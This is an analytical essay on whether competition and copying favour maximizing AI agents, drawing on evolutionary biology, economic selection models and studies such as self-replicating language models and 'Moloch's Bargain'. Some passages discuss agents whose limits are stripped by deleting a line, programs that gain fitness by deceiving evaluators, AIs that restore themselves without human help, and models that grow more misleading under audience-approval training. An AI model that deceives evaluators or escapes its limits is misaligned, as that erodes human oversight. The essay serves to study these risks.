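AI agents easily meet the requirement of frequent replacement, because an owner pays for every hour that an instance runs and can end it at any time. Like the protected nanodevices, they will get practically no new designs from copying errors, since a computer can detect a single changed bit in a copy by comparing short checksums, without any encryption. The notes that agents share are more like the faulty robot arm, because they pass on a habit without changing the design. But the arm's advantage was one part in 100 million, and a cheat that gets past the checker could give an agent a much larger apparent advantage.

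### Taking out a limit needs only one round

The listed requirements apply to cumulative adaptation, the building of new traits through many rounds of variation and selection. The reader who questioned these requirements in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of nanobots that replicate until a separate circuit switches replication off. A mutation breaks the circuit in one nanobot, and its descendants never stop replicating. The machinery for replicating already existed, so sorting needs only that one mutation to make these descendants more common.

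A bounded-aim design may be in the same situation. A freight agent instructed to contact ten carriers and then stop is able to contact an eleventh. If its instructions are 500 lines long, picking out the line to delete to remove that limit takes about nine yes-or-no choices. Yudkowsky estimates that the complicated features of a corporation take hundreds. So competition could still favour maximizers despite his argument, at least where a maximizer is just a bounded design with a line missing.

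Some limits are harder to remove. A model trained to tend to stop early may need more training to lose that tendency. A small model that can only book freight would need new abilities before it could pursue anything larger. It is still unclear where new traits come from in designs like these.

The nanobot's circuit breaks by accident, but such an accident is nearly impossible when a computer checks each copy, so someone has to remove an AI agent's limit deliberately. This could be a customer who edits the instructions, a developer who trains a successor, or an agent with permission to rewrite its own instructions. Exact copying then preserves the unlimited version as faithfully as it preserved the limited one. The unlimited version may not spread, however, because an agent that contacts carriers all night might run up a bigger bill than it saves.

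The new version's starting share also affects how quickly it spreads. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, prove that selection alone can take arbitrarily long to adapt a population if the best behaviour is rare enough at the start. With growth factors of 1.10 and 1.00, every tenfold reduction in the faster design's starting share adds about 24 generations. A mutant nanobot starts as one in billions, but a developer who likes the unlimited design can give it a tenth of the chips on the first day.

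### Language models that copy themselves

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built language models that reproduce with errors. Most have between 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In the first experiments, each organism inherits a piece of program code that trains a small model to output that same code. A sandbox runs the code without editing it, then prompts the trained model, and the model's output becomes the code of its offspring. Mistakes in the output are the mutations.

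The first ancestor's code was 1,791 bytes long. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. None of the others worked, because almost any change to working code breaks it. One saved its finished model under a garbled name, so the sandbox could not find it.

Hintze deliberately built a poor replicator so that selection would have variation to act on. Its settings, such as model size and learning speed, depended on 48 lines that could change without breaking the program. Only about 5.5 percent of its offspring were exact copies. A hundred organisms then competed with equal computing budgets, and those that used less computing to train themselves could produce more offspring. After 16 generations, 92 percent of offspring were exact copies. The improvement came from two mutations that spread through the whole population. Each deleted a line break, which disabled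 two of the 48 lines. One mutation made the model larger, and the other made it learn faster.

Selection had improved copying, and better copying leaves selection with less variation. In another experiment, this process ran to completion. The organisms passed on their weights directly, using a program that copied the weights and altered a few at random. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations, and scored them on a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. The ancestor made the right move in half the trials, and its working descendants averaged only 57 to 60 percent. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as damage to the copying program built up.

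In twelve populations at that rate, however, a mutation inserted two characters into the line of code that altered the weights, turning the rest of the line into a comment, which the computer ignores. Organisms with this change had no defective offspring, so they took over. For 20 generations, every child had exactly the same weights as its parent. These populations were safe from further damage, but they had also stopped evolving. Hintze then tried giving a fitness of zero to every child identical to its parent, and all 80 populations under that rule died out.

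The frozen populations are a real case of the nanobot story. A two-character edit disabled a function and spread by sorting because it brought an immediate benefit. Its only drawback was that it prevented later improvements, which did not stop it from spreading because selection acts on immediate effects.

One lineage did master the game, reaching a perfect score after 107 steps. Its code varied only the 64 letters that controlled play and copied most of the rest unchanged. Companies do something similar when they keep a model's weights fixed and try different instructions. Exact copying and variation are compatible if they apply to different parts of the design.

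Traits that did not affect success decayed. One lineage carried 100 facts, written as questions and answers, that had no effect on its fitness. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had changed, and the model could answer 84 of the questions. A limit on an AI agent's aims could wear away in the same way if it brought in no business and copying was inexact, whereas exact copying would preserve it.

An early run shows how much the definition of success matters. Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used to replicate, without requiring that their offspring work. A mutant that barely trained its model filled 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17, and the population went extinct in generation 18.

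Evolving larger models by these methods takes a lot of computation. Hintze had a model with 0.6 billion parameters teach an untrained one. After two days on a data-centre chip, the student beat chance on a set of standard tests by about a third as much as the teacher did. Commercial designs will get their variation from deliberate changes made by people or AI systems, and a theory of their evolution has to allow for that.

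### When AI systems design their successors

Harris's model is an attempt at such a theory. It starts with one program that writes successors, which write successors of their own, so the possible programs form a branching tree. Program m writes program n with a probability Qₙₘ that depends only on program m. A program's fitness is the computing power that people allocate to its descendants, so people control which branches grow but not which programs appear on them. The tree is enormous, since the number of different programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits.

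Fitness need not rise in this model. If each program writes exactly one successor, which is always worse than its parent, people can cut the successor's computing power but have no better branch to give it to. A decline in fitness can also lead to later success, so Harris follows the long-run growth of a program's whole family of descendants. No descendant's family can outgrow its ancestor's in the long run, because the ancestor's family includes it. Branches that can no longer grow as fast as the best ones may do well for a time, but their share eventually shrinks to nothing.

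Harris proves that average fitness converges to the highest reachable level under two conditions. Fitness must have an upper bound, and every program must have at least some fixed chance, η, of leaving a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and only ever copies itself. Almost all programs then end up with fitness close to that level.

A numerical example makes the proof easier to follow. If the highest reachable fitness is 2 and η is 0.1, the threshold can be 1.9, a little below the maximum. All locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 then form a reserve.

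- Nothing leaves the reserve, since locked copies produce only more of themselves. Some reachable program has a fitness of, say, 1.95, so the reserve comes to contain a line that multiplies by 1.95 in every generation.
- The programs outside the reserve multiply by at most 1.9. Those with a fitness of 1.9 or less cannot do better than that. Those with a higher fitness send at least a tenth of their successors into the reserve, so they add at most 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 to the population outside it.

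The reserve therefore grows faster, and its share approaches 100 percent. The argument works for any threshold between 1.8 and 2, so average fitness must approach 2.

In the theorem, locked copies are exact copies that preserve the designs already found while other successors go on searching. A good design could be lost without them, but nothing new would appear if every successor were a locked copy. Developers partly meet the theorem's condition by storing old weights, though a stored file with no running instances has no share of the population. To meet it fully, a developer would have to keep running its old designs and give them computing power in proportion to their fitness, but developers often withdraw an old model once they have a better one.

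If fitness has no upper bound, the result can fail. For example, each new best program might be so successful that its successors swamp all the locked copies made so far. If 10 percent of those successors are locked copies, 10 percent are better programs and 80 percent are useless, then about 80 percent of the population is useless in every generation, even as average fitness rises steeply. Harris shows that average fitness must repeatedly reach ever higher levels, but it is not known whether it can keep falling back in between. In practice, the supply of chips limits fitness, though that limit might be too far off to matter during a period of very fast improvement.

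Even when fitness converges, how good the result is depends on how well fitness matches what people want. If the average usefulness of programs varies smoothly with their fitness, expected usefulness settles at its value for the fittest programs. But if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, one remains possible even when bad programs are a vanishing share of the total.

Harris applies this to deception. Suppose a program can gain up to 1.5 units of fitness by being capable and up to 0.5 more by misleading its evaluators, so that reaching the maximum of 2 requires being as capable and as deceptive as possible. If programs inherit the two traits independently, and fitness converges to its maximum, the whole population ends up that way. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment. Programs might still exploit the tests, but deceiving people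 would no longer increase their fitness.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the two contributions add up. If people cut off programs they caught deceiving them, or if deception took effort away from useful work, the fittest program might not deceive at all. Harris also leaves out communication between AIs, the merging of designs, and any reaction by AIs to what people do.

The same argument can be made about ignoring limits instead of deception. If ignoring limits adds to an agent's fitness whatever its abilities, then limits disappear under Harris's conditions. But people set the fitness in this model, and if they give less computing power to agents that exceed their limits, selection favours agents that stay within their limits, by the same theorem. The fittest reachable designs, which the theorem is about, are maximizers only if the people who allocate chips reward maximizing.

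Lo and Zhao find that results similarly depend on the evaluator. They compare three processes: selection alone, selection among individuals that also learn and pass on what they learned, and a process in which agents generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. When learning is effective enough, the third process adapts fastest, and testing more variants always speeds it up, although on hard problems the gain approaches a ceiling. If the test rewards the wrong behaviour, however, testing more variants only brings the population to that behaviour sooner, while its measured performance improves. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, but it may be slow. An AI that designs its own variants can therefore supply plenty of variation and still be better at finding what scores well on its own test than at finding what succeeds in the market.

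### Luck when there are few deciders

A good design can also disappear through bad luck, particularly when it is new. Yudkowsky cites a rule that, in a large population, a beneficial mutation's chance of spreading to everyone is about twice its advantage. A gene with a 3 percent advantage has about a 6 percent chance.

For AI agents, the size of the population depends on who makes the choices. Suppose ten companies each run 100,000 instances of one design, and one of the companies has a variant that is 1 percent more successful. In every round, each company picks a design at random, with odds proportional to how many companies use it and how successful it is. In the first round, each has a 10.09 percent chance of picking the variant. Sooner or later all ten use the same design. A standard approximation from population genetics gives the chance that it is the variant:

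chance of takeover ≈ (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Here s is the advantage and N is the number of independent deciders. With s = 0.01 and N = 10, the variant has about a 10.9 percent chance of taking over. A variant with no advantage would have a 10 percent chance, so the advantage adds less than one percentage point. The million instances don't appear in the formula because there are only ten choices per round.

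| Independent deciders | No advantage | 1% advantage | 10% advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 10.9% | 21% |
| 100 | 1% | 2.3% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 2.0% | 18% |

With a million decision-makers, a 1 percent advantage makes a variant about 20,000 times as likely to take over as it would be by luck alone, but with ten decision-makers the advantage makes hardly any difference.

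Real companies test designs before adopting them, and with enough exact copies they can reliably measure a difference of 1 percent. If a company tests carefully and switches to the better design, chance plays a much smaller role than it does in the model. A developer can also bring back a lost variant because it still has the file, whereas a lost gene is usually gone.

Other differences make luck more important. Companies read the same test results and follow one another, so ten of them may amount to only three or four independent decision-makers. One company may run half of all the instances, in which case its mistake affects as many instances as all the other companies' good decisions combined. Contracts and the cost of switching can keep a company with a worse design for years. The model gives good reason not to treat the number of instances as the size of the population, but its 10.9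 percent figure is not a forecast for any actual market.

### How much real models vary

The study of Hugging Face by Laufer and colleagues gives some idea of how quickly traits change. Among about 320,000 pairs of parent and child models, 15 percent of the children had a different licence from their parent, and 23 percent had a different listed task, such as translation or text generation. If every generation changed at these average rates and nothing changed back, 44 percent of lines would still have the original licence after five generations, and 27 percent would still have the original task. Some families on the site are nearly 40 generations deep.

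Most of the changes run in one direction. The 20 most common licences can be ranked so that 84 percent of the switches between them go the same way, and the switches tend to be from restrictive licences to permissive ones. The licence for Google's Gemma models, for example, rules out certain uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the terms. When a child of such a model has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such rules. The change may break the terms of the original licence. A child's description is also shorter, on average about half as long as its parent's.

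Licence restrictions do disappear along a line of descent, and developers remove them in a single step. But a licence is a label that the uploader types in, and changing it takes little effort and doesn't affect the model's behaviour. The rate at which licence restrictions disappear is therefore weak evidence of how often developers remove limits from an agent's aims.

The figures also don't show that selection is at work. Laufer and colleagues measured how child models differ from their parents, which is the second term of the Price equation. They suggest that market pressure explains the direction of the changes, which is plausible. But to show that permissive licences spread by selection, they would also need to measure whether models with those licences have more descendants, because a trait can become common simply through one developer after another introducing it.

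The 1.86 million models also contain less independent variation than one might expect from their number. By the study's counts, almost four fifths of the models that developers made by further training come directly from a model that is not itself recorded as made that way. The average one shares its parent with about 1,250 others. Most of the variety therefore consists of many small changes to a few sets of weights.

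The data don't include the strongest commercial models because their developers don't release the weights. A few companies train these models and thousands of customers write instructions for them, so most of the differences among agents built on them are in the instructions. A limit on what an agent does can be a single line in those instructions.

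## Which designs grow fastest when copied

The design that copying spreads most need not be a maximizer. If designs that stop at "good enough" grew faster, exact copies and quick releases would only make them common sooner. Anyone who claims that competition favours maximizers must therefore explain why maximizers would outgrow their rivals. Economists who have looked for such a reason among firms have reached opposite conclusions.

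### A profit maximizer that always goes bankrupt

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, studied a firm whose earnings depend partly on luck. The firm holds a cash reserve, which grows with earnings and shrinks with losses and dividends. If the reserve reaches zero, the firm closes for good.

They defined profit as the expected present value of all the firm's future dividends. They rejected the expected value of its earnings as a measure because a firm that maximized earnings would keep every dollar as protection against bankruptcy and never pay its investors.

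Each extra dollar in reserve makes bankruptcy less likely, but the effect shrinks as the reserve grows. At some level, b\*, a dollar in reserve is worth the same as a dollar paid out. A maximizing firm pays nothing while its reserve is below b\* and pays out everything above it, so the reserve never grows past b\*. Each time the reserve stands at b\*, there is some chance that a run of losses will empty it before it recovers. The firm faces that chance again and again, so it is certain to fail eventually.

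If the firm earns m a year on average, with variance s, and the interest rate is r, the level can be calculated exactly. Let θ and −λ be the positive and negative solutions of ½sx² + mx − r = 0. Then

b\* = 2 ln(λ/θ) / (θ + λ)

Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million, and the interest rate is 10 percent. Then b\* is about $5.7 million. Starting with that reserve, the firm lasts 27.5 years on average, and its dividends are worth $10 million to its investors.

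Now suppose another firm has the same business and the same starting reserve, but pays out a steady $800,000 a year. If w is the yearly payout and y the starting reserve, its chance of never failing is

1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s)

which comes to about 44 percent. Its dividends are worth only $6.4 million, so its investors give up more than a third of the value they could have had. In return, the firm has a good chance of lasting forever, which the maximizer does not.

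Such a firm may still be able to attract investors. Dutta and Radner found that competition for capital forces every firm to maximize only if the most productive firms can absorb all the money on offer. Otherwise some money goes to less productive firms, and the better firms need only match the returns those firms offer. In the example, the maximizer returns $1.74 in present value for each dollar invested and the steady payer returns $1.11, so both can raise money if investors can get only $1.05 elsewhere.

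Dutta and Radner then let new firms enter at regular intervals. The number of maximizers levels off, because each one eventually fails, while the number of firms that will never fail keeps growing. Eventually, practically none of the surviving firms are maximizers, but this could take centuries. If nine maximizers and one steady payer like those above start every year, about 250 maximizers are in business at any time, and more than 550 years pass before they are outnumbered by the steady payers that will never fail.

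### Firms that grow only from their own earnings

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, found that selection favours maximizing firms if firms can grow only from their own earnings and luck plays no part. In their main model, each firm has one owner, who spends part of its revenue and uses the rest to buy the next period's inputs. A maximizing firm gets as much revenue as it can from that input budget. If two owners are equally patient and one firm consistently earns a higher return, the other firm's share of capital falls to zero.

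Patience affects growth because it determines how much an owner reinvests. In several of the paper's examples, owners reinvest a fixed fraction of revenue, and more patient owners reinvest a larger fraction. A less profitable firm can therefore outgrow a maximizing one if its owner is more patient, just as the satisficer that reinvested all its profit outgrew the maximizer that paid its profit out.

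Even with equally patient owners, the most efficient methods can disappear. Blume and Easley simulated four firms that each turn one unit of input into a different mix of two goods:

| Firm | Good x | Good y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Firms 1 and 2 together can produce more of both goods than firm 3 or firm 4 can from the same input. Yet when buyers want the two goods in nearly fixed proportions, only firms 3 and 4 survive. When one good is scarce, its price is high and capital flows to the firms that make mostly that good. They then produce too much, the price collapses, and the other good becomes scarce.

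A simplified calculation shows why this hurts specialists. Suppose only the scarce good has value, and the two goods take turns being scarce. Firm 1 earns 1 in one period and 0.1 in the next, an average of 0.55. Firm 4 earns 0.3 and 0.7, an average of 0.5. But each period's earnings pay for the next period's inputs, so growth depends on the two earnings multiplied together. The result is 0.10 for firm 1 and 0.21 for firm 4, so firm 4 outgrows firm 1 despite its lower average.

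The simulation doesn't require firms 3 and 4 to be maximizers, so maximizers can lose even where firms grow only from their earnings. In a related simulation, a newcomer that used firm 1's methods started with a third of all the capital and still lost it. But firms 3 and 4 would disappear if firms 1 and 2 merged and a single owner divided the capital between the two. A developer that runs several AI designs can divide its chips among them in the same way, so it could keep a useful specialist running through a bad period.

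### Where the money comes from

The two results depend on different assumptions about money. In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm that maximizes profit also decides how much to pay its investors. Extra capital brings diminishing returns, so the firm soon prefers paying investors to keeping the money, and then bad luck can ruin it. In Blume and Easley's model, the owner's patience determines the payout, and the firm only has to use the rest well. Each extra dollar of inputs earns as much as the last at given prices, and there is no bad luck. In both models, keeping more money in the firm helps it survive.

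Outside finance doesn't reliably favor maximizing firms. When Blume and Easley added a capital market in which every investor forecasts correctly, non-maximizing firms never received any money, so there were none for selection to remove. When some investors forecast badly, a firm's survival depended on whether its backers kept their wealth. In one example, an investor always puts an eighth of his savings into a wasteful firm. Another investor expects the prices that would hold if everybody were right. Those prices don't hold while the first investor has money, so the better-informed investor also makes mistakes, and ends up with all the wealth only by starting with more than 99.9 percent of it.

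AI agents share features with both models. Until the freight agent runs out of shipments, each new instance earns about as much as the last, which is close to Blume and Easley's assumption. But the agent's earnings are uncertain, as Dutta and Radner assume, and its owner may need outside money to rent chips.

In Dutta and Radner's model, the argument that the market selects maximizers works only if the most productive firm can be copied instantly and without limit. If there is any delay, investors can also fund less productive firms, so some firms need not maximize. An AI agent's file can be copied almost this easily, but its chips, customers and contracts cannot.

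Copying also makes bankruptcy less of a threat to a design than to a firm. If a company that runs the freight agent fails, another company can run the same file. Owners who use a maximizing design could go bankrupt one after another while the design kept spreading. The threat to a design is an event that stops most of its instances at once.

### The highest average and the fastest growth

A design is growth-optimal if it has the highest long-run compounded growth rate. When a design multiplies by a different factor in each generation, this rate is

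long-run growth rate = average of ln(growth factor)

One design's growth advantage over another is the difference between their growth rates. The rates use average logarithms because growth factors multiply over time. A design that triples and then shrinks to a quarter of that number has an average growth factor of 1.625, but it ends with three quarters of the instances it started with.

Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe the same idea in betting, where the Kelly rule, published in 1956, tells a gambler how to make wealth grow fastest. Suppose a trading agent can repeatedly bet part of its funds at even odds, with a 60 percent chance of winning each time:

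| Share of funds staked | Average gain per bet | Long-run growth rate per bet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2% | 0.015 |
| 20% | 4% | 0.020 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.002 |
| 100% | 20% | ruin at the first loss |

The agent with the highest average gain stakes everything on every bet. After ten bets, its funds average 6.2 times the starting amount, but it has a 99.4 percent chance of having nothing left. The average is high only because the agent ends with 1,024 times its starting amount if it wins all ten bets.

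An agent that stakes 20 percent of its money grows it fastest. One with a fixed limit of 10 percent still gets three quarters of that growth rate, while one that stakes 40 percent slowly loses its money. So when the best stake is uncertain, a limit that is somewhat too strict reduces growth much less than one that is too loose.

This shows that an agent that maximizes expected profit can lose to an agent with a limit. But no agent with a limit would outgrow one that maximizes its long-run growth rate, so whether competition favours maximizers depends on what they maximize.

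Selection in investment markets works similarly. Blume and Easley report that if one trader's rule gives the highest expected growth rate of wealth share, that trader eventually holds all the wealth. A trader who is rational by economists' standards may use a different rule and lose to traders who are not. In 2002 they conjectured that selection among firms facing uncertainty would likewise favour those with the highest expected logarithm of revenue.

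### Why it matters that copies fail together

Whether a design's average growth or its compounded growth matters more depends on how its instances fail. Suppose each instance normally leaves two instances in the next generation, but has a 5 percent chance of failing and leaving none. If there are a million instances and they fail independently, close to 50,000 fail in each generation, and the number of instances reliably multiplies by 1.90. In that case, the average predicts the design's growth very well.

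If a fault in the shared weights stops every instance in 5 percent of generations, the average growth factor is still 1.90 per generation. But the design doubles only until the first fault, which eliminates it. It has less than an 8 percent chance of lasting 50 generations.

Copies of one design share its weights and instructions, and often its data centres and chips, so a single fault can affect all of them. Lo and Zhao assume such shared faults in their model of AIs that either help people or only replicate, and their theorem identifies which mixture of the two behaviours grows fastest. Each generation in the model corresponds to a release cycle of training and deployment, which lasts three months to a year.

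In a normal generation, an instance that only replicates leaves m successors. An instance that helps people gives up a fraction c of its resources and leaves m(1 − c). With probability p, a shock hits the whole lineage, and an instance then leaves successors only if someone restores it. In the simplest case, people restore every instance that helped and none of the others, and each restored instance leaves one successor. If a share f of the lineage helps, its long-run growth rate is

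p ln(f) + (1 − p) ln(m(1 − cf))

The part with ln(f) is the effect of shocks, and a lineage that helps more survives them better. The rest is growth in normal times, which helping slows.

Lo and Zhao give an example with a shock probability of 0.05, a helping cost of 0.10 and a yield, m, of 2. An instance that only replicates leaves 0.95 × 2 = 1.90 successors on average. One that helps leaves 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1.8 = 1.76. Working through the formula for six lineages gives:

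| Share of instances helping | Average successors | Growth rate per generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.90 | extinct at the first shock |
| 10% | 1.89 | 0.534 |
| 25% | 1.87 | 0.565 |
| 50% | 1.83 | 0.575 |
| 75% | 1.80 | 0.570 |
| 100% | 1.76 | 0.558 |

The lineage with the highest average dies out, and an even mixture grows fastest. Lo and Zhao simulated these six lineages for 200 generations, starting with equal numbers of each. The lineage that only replicated vanished at the first shock. Runs of shocks temporarily favoured the more helpful lineages, and long calm periods favoured the less helpful ones, but the even mixture became the most common over time.

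The best share balances the two effects. Helping slightly more raises the shock part of the growth rate by p/f per unit of extra helping and lowers the normal part by (1 − p)c/(1 − cf). The two are equal when f = p/c, which is 0.05/0.10, or one half. If p is greater than c, the best lineage always helps.

### What the theorem requires

The general theorem allows for mistakes by people and for AIs that can restore themselves. Let s be the chance that people restore an instance that helped, and 1 − s the chance that they restore one that didn't. Let h be the AIs' own capacity for restoring instances, as a fraction of people's capacity. If people give no rewards in normal times, the growth-optimal share is

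f\* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

or 0 if this is negative, and 1 if it is above 1. The p/c term is the value of helping as insurance. The next term is the protection that lineages get through people's mistakes without helping, and the last is the protection they can provide for themselves.

In the example, if people identify the right instances 90 percent of the time, the best share falls from 50 to 38 percent. Below about 74 percent accuracy, selection favours not helping at all. Even if people make no mistakes, the same happens once AIs have about 53 percent of people's capacity to restore them.

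Rewards in normal times can have a larger effect than restoration after a shock. If people judge perfectly and give helpful instances an extra 10 percent of the normal yield, the reward makes up for what those instances lose by helping. Helping all the time then produces the fastest growth, however rare shocks are.

Nobody has good estimates of these numbers. Lo and Zhao have no record of failures from which to estimate how often such shocks occur, so they drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, with shock probabilities from 0.1 to 5 percent. Without rewards or self-restoration, selection favoured some helping in 7.9 percent of the combinations. The share rose to 48.5 percent when they assumed that people judge much more accurately. These percentages depend on the assumed ranges and are not forecasts, but they suggest that restoration alone would often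 be too weak an incentive.

The mixture also requires instances of one lineage to behave differently from one another. If they all choose the same action in each generation, a shock while they are replicating leaves no helpful instances to restore. Lo and Zhao show that, apart from ties, the best lineage then either always helps or never does, and in the example it always helps. Exact copies may well act alike, so a developer who wanted a mixture might have to make each instance choose at random.

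Most real failures would also be less final than the extinction in the example, because developers keep their model files and can restart a design after an outage. They may choose which design to restart by how much money it made, which would protect profitable designs whether or not they helped anyone.

### Helping is different from stopping early

Lo and Zhao call instances that help people "aligned" and instances that only replicate "self-directed". This distinction is separate from the one between satisficers and maximizers. A freight agent is an aligned maximizer if it looks for every possible saving and passes the savings on to its customers instead of paying for more copies. It is a self-directed satisficer if it accepts the first adequate quote and spends its whole surplus on copies of itself.

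The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether maximizers outgrow satisficers, but it does show how a design that gives up some growth can outgrow one that gives up none. If regulators shut down every instance of a freight agent after some broke the law, then let only those that had stayed within their limits restart, the limits would have worked as insurance. But if the regulators banned the whole design or let every instance restart, staying within the limits would have brought no advantage.

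### Training models to win over an audience

The theory leaves open whether pursuing a goal harder wins more business in practice. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested a related question by training language models to win contests for an audience's approval. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each task used 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

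The audience consisted of 20 characters played by another model, GPT-4o mini. Each character read two competing messages, gave its thoughts and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writer on the message that most of the audience preferred. This resembles a round of selection, since only the winning message shapes the next version of the writer. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained the writer to predict what the audience had thought of both messages.

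El and Zou used GPT-4o to check the messages for misrepresentation of products, disinformation and other harms. With text feedback, the results were:

| Model and task | Contests won against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
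| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. One trained model still described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also became more common. Harm increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm.

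People responded much as the simulated audience did. El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches, and people preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent). El and Zou did not run the same check for campaign statements or social media posts.

The link between winning and deception is weaker than the overall pattern suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became misleading more often but won hardly any more contests. Llama's social media posts won more contests while spreading less disinformation. The experiment also did not test whether the winning messages would still have won without their false claims, so some of the deception may have been a side effect of training that brought no advantage.

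The results fit Hendrycks's claim that competition erodes limits better than the claim that it favours maximizers. Training weakened the models' adherence to an instruction to be truthful, but both the trained and untrained models wrote one message and stopped, without searching for a better one.

El and Zou also trained models on an audience's choices rather than observing a market. No seller paid to run the models, no customer returned a product, and no design gained instances by winning. Running costs and returns could reverse the result. In 1,000 contests, the trained Llama model won about 59 more sales than an even split and made about three more misleading pitches than before training. The deception would cancel that gain only if each extra misleading pitch cost the seller as much as about 18 sales. For Qwen's social media posts, the gain would disappear if each false post cost as much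 as two or three lost contests.

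## How fast selection works: growth advantages, generations and release cycles

In El and Zou's experiment, the trained Llama model won 55.9 percent of its sales contests against the untrained one. Suppose that sellers using the two models met in random pairs, and that every sale paid for one new instance. Each trained instance would then leave about 12 percent more successors than each untrained one. If the trained model kept the same advantage in every generation, it would need nearly 80 generations to grow from 1 percent of all instances to 99 percent. That would take about 80 days if a generation lasted a day, or 80 years if it lasted a year.

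### From 1 percent to 99 percent

Suppose two designs share the available chips, and the favoured one has a share x of the instances. With a growth advantage of s, the ratio of favoured instances to other instances, x/(1 − x), multiplies by eˢ in every generation. After t generations,

ln(xₜ/(1 − xₜ)) = ln(x₀/(1 − x₀)) + st

At 1 percent the ratio is 1 to 99, and at 99 percent it is 99 to 1, so it has to grow by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.19, which gives

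takeover time = 9.19 / s

With an advantage of 0.01, or about 1 percent per generation, the takeover needs 919 generations. If the design keeps that advantage however short the generations are, the time in years is:

| One generation is | Time from 1% to 99% |
| --- | --- |
| a quarterly release | 230 years |
| a week | 18 years |
| a day | 2.5 years |

The change would be hard to notice for most of the first half of this period. After a quarter of the time, the favoured design still has only 9 percent of the instances. A design that starts as one instance in a million needs about twice as long. If there are several rivals, the formula applies to each separately, and the rival whose growth rate is closest to the favoured design's takes longest to displace.

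### An advantage per generation or per year

Hendrycks writes that selection depends on the number of generations, not absolute time, and that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. But more generations speed up selection only if the advantage per generation stays the same as generations get shorter, which is usually not the case for an agent that earns its copies by working.

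Suppose two freight agents each cost $4,800 a year to run. One brings in $6,000 a year and the other $5,400, and once a year their owners spend the whole surplus on more instances. The first design then grows by 25 percent a year and the second by 12.5 percent. The first has a growth advantage of 0.105 per year, so the takeover takes 87 years.

Now suppose the owners buy new instances every day, so that there are 365 generations a year. In one day an agent earns only a 365th of its yearly surplus, so the advantage per generation shrinks accordingly. It adds up to 0.125 over the year, which shortens the takeover by 13 years, to 74 years, because each new instance starts earning sooner. If the advantage had stayed at 0.105 per generation, the takeover would have taken 87 days. Buying instances every hour instead of every day would gain the owners almost nothing more.

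The time therefore depends on how much more the favoured design earns in a year relative to what an instance costs. With daily reinvestment and a running cost of $4,800, the figures are:

| Yearly growth advantage | Extra surplus per instance per year | Growth relative to the rival in one year | Time from 1% to 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | $480 | 1.1-fold | 92 years |
| 1 | $4,800 | 2.7-fold | 9.2 years |
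| 3 | $14,400 | 20-fold | 3.1 years |

Copying makes the lower rows of the table possible. A bakery, by contrast, could hardly open twenty new branches within a year, however much it earned. But copying doesn't supply the surplus, so an agent that earns only $480 a year more than its rival takes 92 years to displace it, however quickly its owner can make copies.

A design can lose share while its number of instances grows. If the world's capacity for running agents keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated, a design with a yearly advantage of 3 that starts at 1 percent of instances will have 17 percent a year later. Its rivals' share falls from 99 to 83 percent, but they have almost four times as many instances as before. Owners of the losing designs may see rising sales and feel no need to change anything.

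Short generations speed up selection when each round includes a new test. A company could use a program to score variants of an agent's instructions and drop the worse ones, running a thousand rounds an hour. A variant with an advantage of 0.01 per round would take over in 55 minutes. This process selects for test scores. Success in the market takes longer to observe, because a manufacturer has to wait weeks to learn whether its shipment reached Rotterdam on time and whether the carrier sent an unexpected bill.

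### How strongly markets select among ordinary firms

Economists have found a surprisingly weak link between how efficient a firm is and how fast it grows. In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) studied 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States between 2000 and 2007. They started from the prediction that a firm gains market share when its productivity is above its industry's average. This prediction has the same form as the rule for the shares of AI designs.

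They first split the growth of each industry's productivity into two parts:

change in industry productivity = Σ (firm's share × change in its productivity) + Σ (change in firm's share × its productivity)

Each firm's share is its share of the industry's workers, and the formula averages any quantity that isn't itself a change over the two years compared. The first sum measures how much firms improved. The second measures selection, because it is positive when workers move to the more productive firms. In the median industry, selection accounted for 10 percent of productivity growth in France, 9 percent in the United States and 6 percent in Britain. In Germany the figure was −1 percent, so workers moved slightly towards less productive firms. No industry stood out as consistently selective. In textiles, for example, selection contributed 57 percent in France, but its contribution was negative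 in the other three countries.

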